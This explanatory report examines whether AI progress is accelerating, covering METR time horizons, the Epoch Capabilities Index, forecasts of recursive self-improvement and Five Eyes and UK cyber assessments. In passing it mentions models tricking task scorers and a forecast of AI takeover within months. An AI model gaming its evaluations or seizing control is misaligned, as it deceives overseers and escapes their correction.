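# Is AI Progress Accelerating, and How Do Officials Judge What It Means for Security?

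## What acceleration means and how the pace of AI is measured

Artificial intelligence progresses when newer systems can do things that older ones could not, or can do the same things more reliably. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of that progress. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, have improved fast since 2023 on the main measures that researchers maintain. Progress can be fast without accelerating, and researchers disagree about whether the rate is increasing.

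The pace of AI progress matters to governments because it determines how long officials have to prepare between the first credible sign of a dangerous capability and its use by an adversary. These officials are ministers, legislators, intelligence and cyber agencies, and the government institutes that test AI models for security risks. Preparation is slow because a bill needs a majority and a power company cannot replace vulnerable software overnight. If progress accelerates, the time available shrinks while officials are still preparing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) raises a related worry that AI systems helping to build their successors could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond.

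The most widely used measures of AI's pace come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, and the research group Epoch AI. METR began in 2023 to help the public and policymakers understand how fast AI was moving, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) name US Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates of a slowdown whom METR's best-known chart helped to motivate.

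### Level, rate and acceleration

METR's chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. A model's level is its time horizon at release. The rate of progress is how quickly the horizons of successive models grow, which researchers usually express as a doubling time. Acceleration would mean that the doubling time gets shorter.

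METR could overstate what AI models can do and still be right about how fast they are improving. The critic Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons far exceed what models manage on real research work. He also concedes that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap amounts to only seven doublings. If the gap stayed constant, the true horizons would be shorter than METR's but would double just as fast. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would mean that the true horizons are growing more slowly than METR's.

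The word "exponential" causes most of the confusion. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and, with logarithms taken on both sides,

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second equation describes a straight line with a slope of 1/d doublings per day, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Ord expresses the same fact with the differential equation dA/dt = kA, where k is the proportional growth rate. Exponential growth is steady in the sense that k stays constant, however steep the trend is.

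On an ordinary chart the same data curve upwards, because going from four hours to eight adds more hours than going from one to two. Someone who counts hours gained per year could fairly call that acceleration. Researchers who look for acceleration generally use a logarithmic scale instead, because an extra minute is a large gain for a model that manages one-minute tasks and a trivial one for a model that manages ten-hour tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, takes the logarithm of the horizon before looking for any bend in the trend.

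In January 2026 METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged version of its measurements, which gives a doubling time for each of three periods. The number of doublings in a year is 365 divided by the doubling time in days, and the yearly growth factor is 2 raised to that number. The last column shows how long a horizon would take to grow from one hour to 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of human work.

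| Period | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | From one hour to one work month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.9 | about 3.6x | about 48 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | about 7x | about 32 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | about 17x | about 22 months |

Growth of 17x a year means about 47% more doublings per year than growth of 7x. Because growth compounds, the multiples make it look two and a half times as fast. Economists avoid this confusion by quoting growth in natural-log terms, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does when it converts METR's 131-day doubling time into a rate of 1.93 a year (e^1.93 is about 7). The difference is still large for anyone with a deadline, since the last two rows of the table are ten months apart. But the periods in the table overlap, so the rows are not a clean before-and-after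 comparison.

### A jump, a new slope and a steepening slope

Progress can speed up in three ways, and they have very different consequences.

In a one-time jump, capabilities rise suddenly and then resume growing at the old rate. Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days and a new technique immediately quadruples it. Models would then be 262 days ahead of the old schedule and would stay that far ahead.

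The lead over the old trend keeps growing if the change in slope lasts. For example, if the doubling time drops from 131 days to 89 and stays there, models are about 170 days ahead after one year and about 345 days after two.

When the proportional growth rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ord calls such growth super-exponential if the rate eventually exceeds every constant, and he distinguishes two kinds. Under dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. Under dA/dt = A log A, it grows as a double exponential, which is extremely fast but stays finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the first equation would stop describing the world before that date.

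Epoch AI's analysts expressed these possibilities as eight candidate curves. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is an index score or the logarithm of the horizon. Another uses one line for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering) and a separate line for other models, which allows for both a jump and a new slope. A quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², steepens gradually, while a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), rises to infinity as t approaches t₀.

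The shapes look much alike in their early stages. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four statistical models that fit METR's data about equally well and give similar results for the past, but very different forecasts. Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on which AI models are charted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public releases of the AI company Anthropic, taken alone, could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that this reading no longer works once the company's unreleased models are included.

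### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks whose results a program can score. The 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then times skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they do the tasks for pay. Several people may attempt the same task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. When it has no usable human time, it uses an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%, and the share is much higher among long tasks, since METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

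Then the AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, inside software that gives it tools and returns the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the task.

METR now has, for one model, a success rate at every task length, and it fits a curve to these points. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula:

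p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if β is 1, but only half an hour if β is 0.5.

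The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not separate evidence. In the March note, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that sometimes fails very easy tasks, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% horizon.

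In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Release dates enter the calculation only at this step, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the exponential pattern is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons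 also depend on the kind of work. A January note by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

### Why a rate is easier to measure than a change in it

Any single horizon estimate is imprecise. METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Errors of this size have fairly little effect on the estimated long-run growth rate, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019 and a factor of two at one end barely changes the slope. Estimates of a recent change in that rate are much less reliable, because they depend on the newest models, and the tests contain few tasks hard enough for those models to fail.

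The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

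METR's revisions have also changed the measured rate. When it enlarged the task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changing earlier ones less. The 131-day and 89-day figures predate that correction, so they probably overstate the recent pace slightly. The lengths of the long tasks are also guesses. In its January note on limitations, METR cites a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that if those guesses are wrong in a consistent direction, they could distort the degree of acceleration in 2025.

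Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time are equal increases in difficulty for an AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and compared it with the human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, which supports using a logarithmic scale. But between 2 and 30 minutes it barely rises, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this band between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. Part of the measured growth in that period presumably reflects this unevenness in the scale rather than improvement in the models.

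### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

Epoch AI measures AI progress using ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark is informative for a few years at most, because at first every model fails it and later every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score that can span a longer period.

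Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a formula close to METR's, with an estimated difficulty in place of human time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%, so the gap between the two models is 20 points on WeirdML and 47 points on ARC-AGI.

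Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the scores and not dates or computing power. Two models with no tests in common can still be placed on one scale if each has tests in common with a third model.

The units are arbitrary because the formula predicts the same scores if 50 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Those two scores have no margin of error, and the interval around any other score describes its distance from them. A model that scores 150 is not "15% more capable" than one that scores 130, but rates of progress can be compared. If the frontier gains 14 points a year after gaining 7, it is moving twice as fast,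 regardless of the unit chosen.

The index can change an older model's score even when nobody has retested the model. When a new model does well on a benchmark that its predecessors mostly failed, refitting the index revises the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and slope, and therefore the scores of every model that took the test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models had yet scored well on them. Any search for a change in the trend's slope should therefore use scores from a single edition of the index, since mixing editions could create a bend or hide one.

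The two measures agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. A steady climb in ECI points therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time, and acceleration on either measure means a steeper line. Ho and colleagues measure acceleration by dividing the slope after a break by the slope before it. Their detection method wrongly found acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

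METR used the same kind of ratio in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reported that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one, and METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

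## Three views of the pace among researchers and forecasters

Researchers who have read the same figures about Anthropic disagree about what they mean. Some think AI has begun to speed up AI research, so progress will keep getting faster. Others think the rate rose once and has been steady since. A third group doubts that the tests behind the charts measure the progress that matters. These positions overlap. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues both that the tests overstate progress and that much of Anthropic's speed-up was a lagging company catching up.

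### A feedback loop has begun

Developing an AI model consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding from the results what to try next. If AI systems do part of this work, the next model arrives sooner and, being more capable, can do a larger part. Anthropic made this case in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. It said that the rate of improvement was accelerating and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

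Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded less tentative in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

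Those are a company's statements about its own product. Forecasters reacted far more strongly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the investigators guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of that judgement on trust.

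The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met the definition of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation by AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. Cotra also pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but called for much more and much better evidence.

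The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

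These forecasts changed a lot in a short time. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report, from which they calculate that AI by itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

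If AI really has raised the overall pace of progress by a factor of 1.7, it must have raised researchers' productivity by considerably more, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. Todd estimated in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace.

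Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, expects even less time. In November he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also described a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones. Mowshowitz, who shares many of their concerns, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying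 for months.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument for why AI would get so good at AI research. Patel argues that this research resembles the mathematics at which current models excel, since both contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

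The usual objection is that the easy gains run out. Suppose that doubling an AI system's capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but that the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last. That doubling then takes 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, times as long, so progress slows even though AI is helping more than ever. If research became three times as fast, the next doubling would take two-thirds as long and progress would accelerate. AI can therefore contribute a great deal to its own development without causing runaway growth. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepted in March that self-improvement was real and expected a year or more of rapid progress,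 but denied that it would lead to a fast takeoff.

A shortage of suitable training data could also slow AI progress. AI systems can write mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers prove correct and train their successors on them. This works because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how well this has worked for code and mathematics. Many other kinds of work have no such easy check, so a training loop that runs quickly in software might slow down there.

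It should be fairly easy to see if Lifland and colleagues' expectations for 2027 are wrong. If each new model takes over more of the research, Anthropic's pace should keep rising. One version of the group's calculation assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the factor is still near 1.7 in late 2027, after Anthropic has handed much more of its research to AI, it would be hard to keep believing in a compounding loop.

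### A step up to a faster but steady rate

The slope of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI links the faster trend to these models. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This gave companies a second way to turn computing power into capability, alongside training on more text. Progress could speed up for that reason without AI doing any of the research, and it would not necessarily speed up again.

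But Anthropic's speed-up came more than a year later, when its engineers were handing more and more work to Claude. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, argues that the same explanation can cover both. A post there responding to METR's report separates the index by company. The 2024 bend comes from OpenAI, whose models then led the field, while Anthropic's models show no bend that year. Anthropic's bend came in late 2025, was also about twofold, and also looks like a change from one straight line to another. Each company sped up once, but the frontier as a whole has not doubled its speed twice, which one might expect if a feedback loop had been added to reasoning training.

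nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's bend should not simply be large-scale reasoning training arriving late. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time were not good enough to help much. Norman, Landes and Waterman argued along similar lines in the magazine Scheme in November 2026 that a one-time jump fits the recent data as well as a feedback loop does.

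The difficulty is that Anthropic's speed-up has lasted. Mowshowitz objects that the company's unreleased models do not fit a single jump. This is a good objection to Norman, Landes and Waterman, but a weaker one to nostalgebraist, who expects the new slope to continue. METR's investigators, who had access to evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, offer a stronger reply. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they reason that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has gone on for so long. Because of the redactions, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether reasoning training is one of the causes that should have faded by now.

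The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas instead attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though Naam notes that their analysis leaves open how much AI itself contributed. They find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, mentions sceptics who say that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the bend of late 2025. Whether other spending, such as on compute for experiments, contributed depends on the evidence about Anthropic.

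Todd had worked through several of these possibilities before METR's investigation began. Claude Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up from behind, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. Such a leap brings later progress forward, but a company cannot make its models five times larger every few months.

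Todd made a testable prediction, which few participants in this debate have done. He said that if Mythos was far ahead of trend, its 80% time horizon should be around six hours. Naam's copy of METR's chart shows four hours. That is below Todd's threshold but about four times the horizon he gave for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so the result doesn't strongly support either side.

Progress at a steady rate would still bring very large changes in 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. If four months is right and stays right, time horizons will grow about eightfold during 2027. A second steepening that year at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose lines have already steepened once, would seriously undermine nostalgebraist's explanation unless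 a new training method or a surge in spending accounted for it. A single late steepening at Google or Meta would be consistent with the explanation.

### The charts overstate the progress that matters

Naam argues that tests a program can score favour tidy tasks and leave out most of what makes work difficult, such as unclear goals and results that take judgement to interpret. Naam thinks the best evidence against the charts comes from AI companies' own records, in which models succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. If models need a person to step in that often, they may still be some way from replacing researchers.

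Some who study these records find a smaller gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third of those on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. The larger surprise was on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, where horizons seem to be around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected about four times. Both findings support Naam's premise that results depend heavily on how checkable the work is, but they contradict Naam's estimate of how much worse AI does in ordinary research.

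Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI might not speed up progress even if it could do every task on the list. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology that people will adapt to over time, as they have to others. When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was doing, Narayanan objected to reading it as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process does not guarantee faster progress.

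Narayanan compares AI research to software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since come close to having AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the companies still need their engineers. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, because AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between tasks that is hard to write down. People would then remain a bottleneck even if every task were automated. He adds that in science generally, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures, and that AI may make this worse if everyone gets ideas from the same few models.

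In a keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no single milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Lifland agree that such self-improvement would be a discontinuity, but they disagree about whether the automation seen so far is most of the way to a closed loop.

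Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, often appears on the same side of the debate. However, his best-known recent objection, made in September 2026, was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which concerns the model's level of capability rather than its rate of improvement.

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in the rate of progress. Garicano and Imas's findings suggest one way this could happen. If each unit of progress costs more than the last, a company has to keep increasing its spending just to hold the rate steady, and eventually it will be unable or unwilling to do so.

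The longest forecasts come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI and 2047 as the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be nearer 40% than 50%. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

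That definition explains only part of the gap with the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lifland and colleagues set a similarly high bar, AI that automates all white-collar work, and still give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report, and the institute itself has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But those results give a forecaster who shares Narayanan's view of automation little reason to move a forecast by 20 years.

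Naam and Narayanan would expect test scores to keep climbing in 2027 while real research changes much more slowly. The companies' records could prove them wrong. The gap Naam describes would stop growing if the length of tasks that models complete in everyday work at OpenAI and Google began doubling as fast as METR's horizons do. Narayanan's view would be harder to defend if a company automated nearly all its research tasks and its models then improved several times faster, with no comparable rise in spending.

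### Early arrival does not require acceleration

Both nostalgebraist's account of the trend and Naam's account of the tests can be true. nostalgebraist explains why a line on a chart got steeper, while Naam questions how much work the line represents. The rate of progress on tests may well have risen in 2024 or 2025 and then held steady, while ordinary research improved more slowly. METR's finding at Anthropic is consistent with this because it covers only well-specified tasks.

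Dates of arrival are a separate matter again. Solved for time, the formula for exponential growth shows how long a horizon takes to get from H₀ to a target H*:

T = d × log₂(H*/H₀).

A forecaster can shorten T without changing the doubling time d, either by lowering the target or by deciding that models are already further along. In April, Kokotajlo moved his expected date for an AI that would replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he shortened the doubling time from five and a half months to four. But he also cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower target alone brings the date forward by about six months.

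The same formula converts the dispute over real work into months of delay. Naam finds that horizons estimated from test scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure. If that ratio stayed constant, it would delay arrival by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Redwood Research's factor of two or three would delay it by four to six months. Neither delay is nearly enough to move a date from 2027 to 2050, so it matters a great deal to Naam's case that the gap is widening.

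Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and most of the methods in the table leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| What the method extends | Further speed-up from automation? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue | No | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | No | Late 2027 |
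| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | No | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | Yes | February 2027 (median) |

So someone who thinks the rate stepped up and will rise no further can still expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 or 2028. But those dates depend on the step being real and lasting, since the methods start from the fast pace of 2026. If much of that pace came from Anthropic catching up, the dates are too early. The estimates from staff are also doubtful, because METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

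Todd reached a similar conclusion in the spring from older data. He thought something like AGI would probably arrive within three to four years if the trend continued, and could arrive within one or two if progress accelerated. Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake for people who have to prepare to bet on either. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

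## Officials who see a threat outrunning defences

Cyber security officials have to plan before anyone settles whether AI progress is accelerating. The officials in this section think that AI is strengthening attackers faster than hospitals, banks and power companies are repairing their systems. They rarely mention doubling times and argue mostly from what AI can already do and how slowly organisations respond, although some of their wording implies that progress is also speeding up.

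### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. Six agency heads signed it and addressed it to boards and executives.

The agencies expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they say, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warn that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They give no measurements or probabilities and name no model. Because they do not specify which capability will arrive within months, it will be hard to tell later whether the forecast was right.

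The second claim is easier to assess, and it would hold even without acceleration. If hacking ability grew only as fast as METR's time horizons did on average from 2019 to 2025, a company that reviewed its assumptions once a year would always be working from old ones. In its own summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence agency, ASD, instead attributes outdated assumptions to AI shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. That time could shorten even with today's models, as more attackers start using them.

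Taken literally, one phrase in the joint statement is a claim of acceleration. The agencies write that AI is shrinking the window between discovery and exploitation "ever more quickly", but they offer no figures for this, and it may just be emphasis. When New Zealand's NCSC refers to AI finding and exploiting flaws at "unprecedented speed and scale" in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness* (2026), "speed" means how fast the models work, not how fast they are improving.

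The agencies advise organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates sooner, deal with unsupported software, limit who has access to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledge that none of this is new. The advice would be good even if AI stopped improving, so executives who are unsure what to make of the forecasts can still follow it.

### The UK's assessment to 2028

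The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review on 3 November 2026 alongside a separate assessment of AI and cyber intrusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, and it considers China the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

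UK intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80–90% and "likely" for roughly 55–75%. The ransomware forecast is therefore confident, but a single attack would fulfil it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described something much worse in a lecture at the defence think tank RUSI. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC rates it only "likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across critical infrastructure.

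Horne does not think AI has changed the nature of the threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that at the review's launch he spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", but blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long. Companies had kept obsolete systems running for one more year, postponed upgrades and bought services on price alone. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, from the trade body techUK, similarly says that the threat has grown faster than the UK's defences, but that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible.

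This part of the NCSC's view has hardly changed since May 2025, although frontier models have improved a great deal. In its previous assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. It also thought that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. In the new review, it still judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. The relevant chapter, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), instead predicts gains in the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

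The NCSC's incident figures do not yet show the rise that Horne fears. In the year to 31 August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. The year before, there were 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). Unless the NCSC changed its criteria, serious incidents fell by about 60% during a year of rapid AI progress.

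That is evidence against the claim that AI has already overwhelmed British defences, but weaker evidence against the NCSC's forecasts, which cover the next two years. The count also ends before October, when researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, one of the most widely used programming languages for websites, and government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline. Horne called these flaws the best recent example of the danger, and the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about them.

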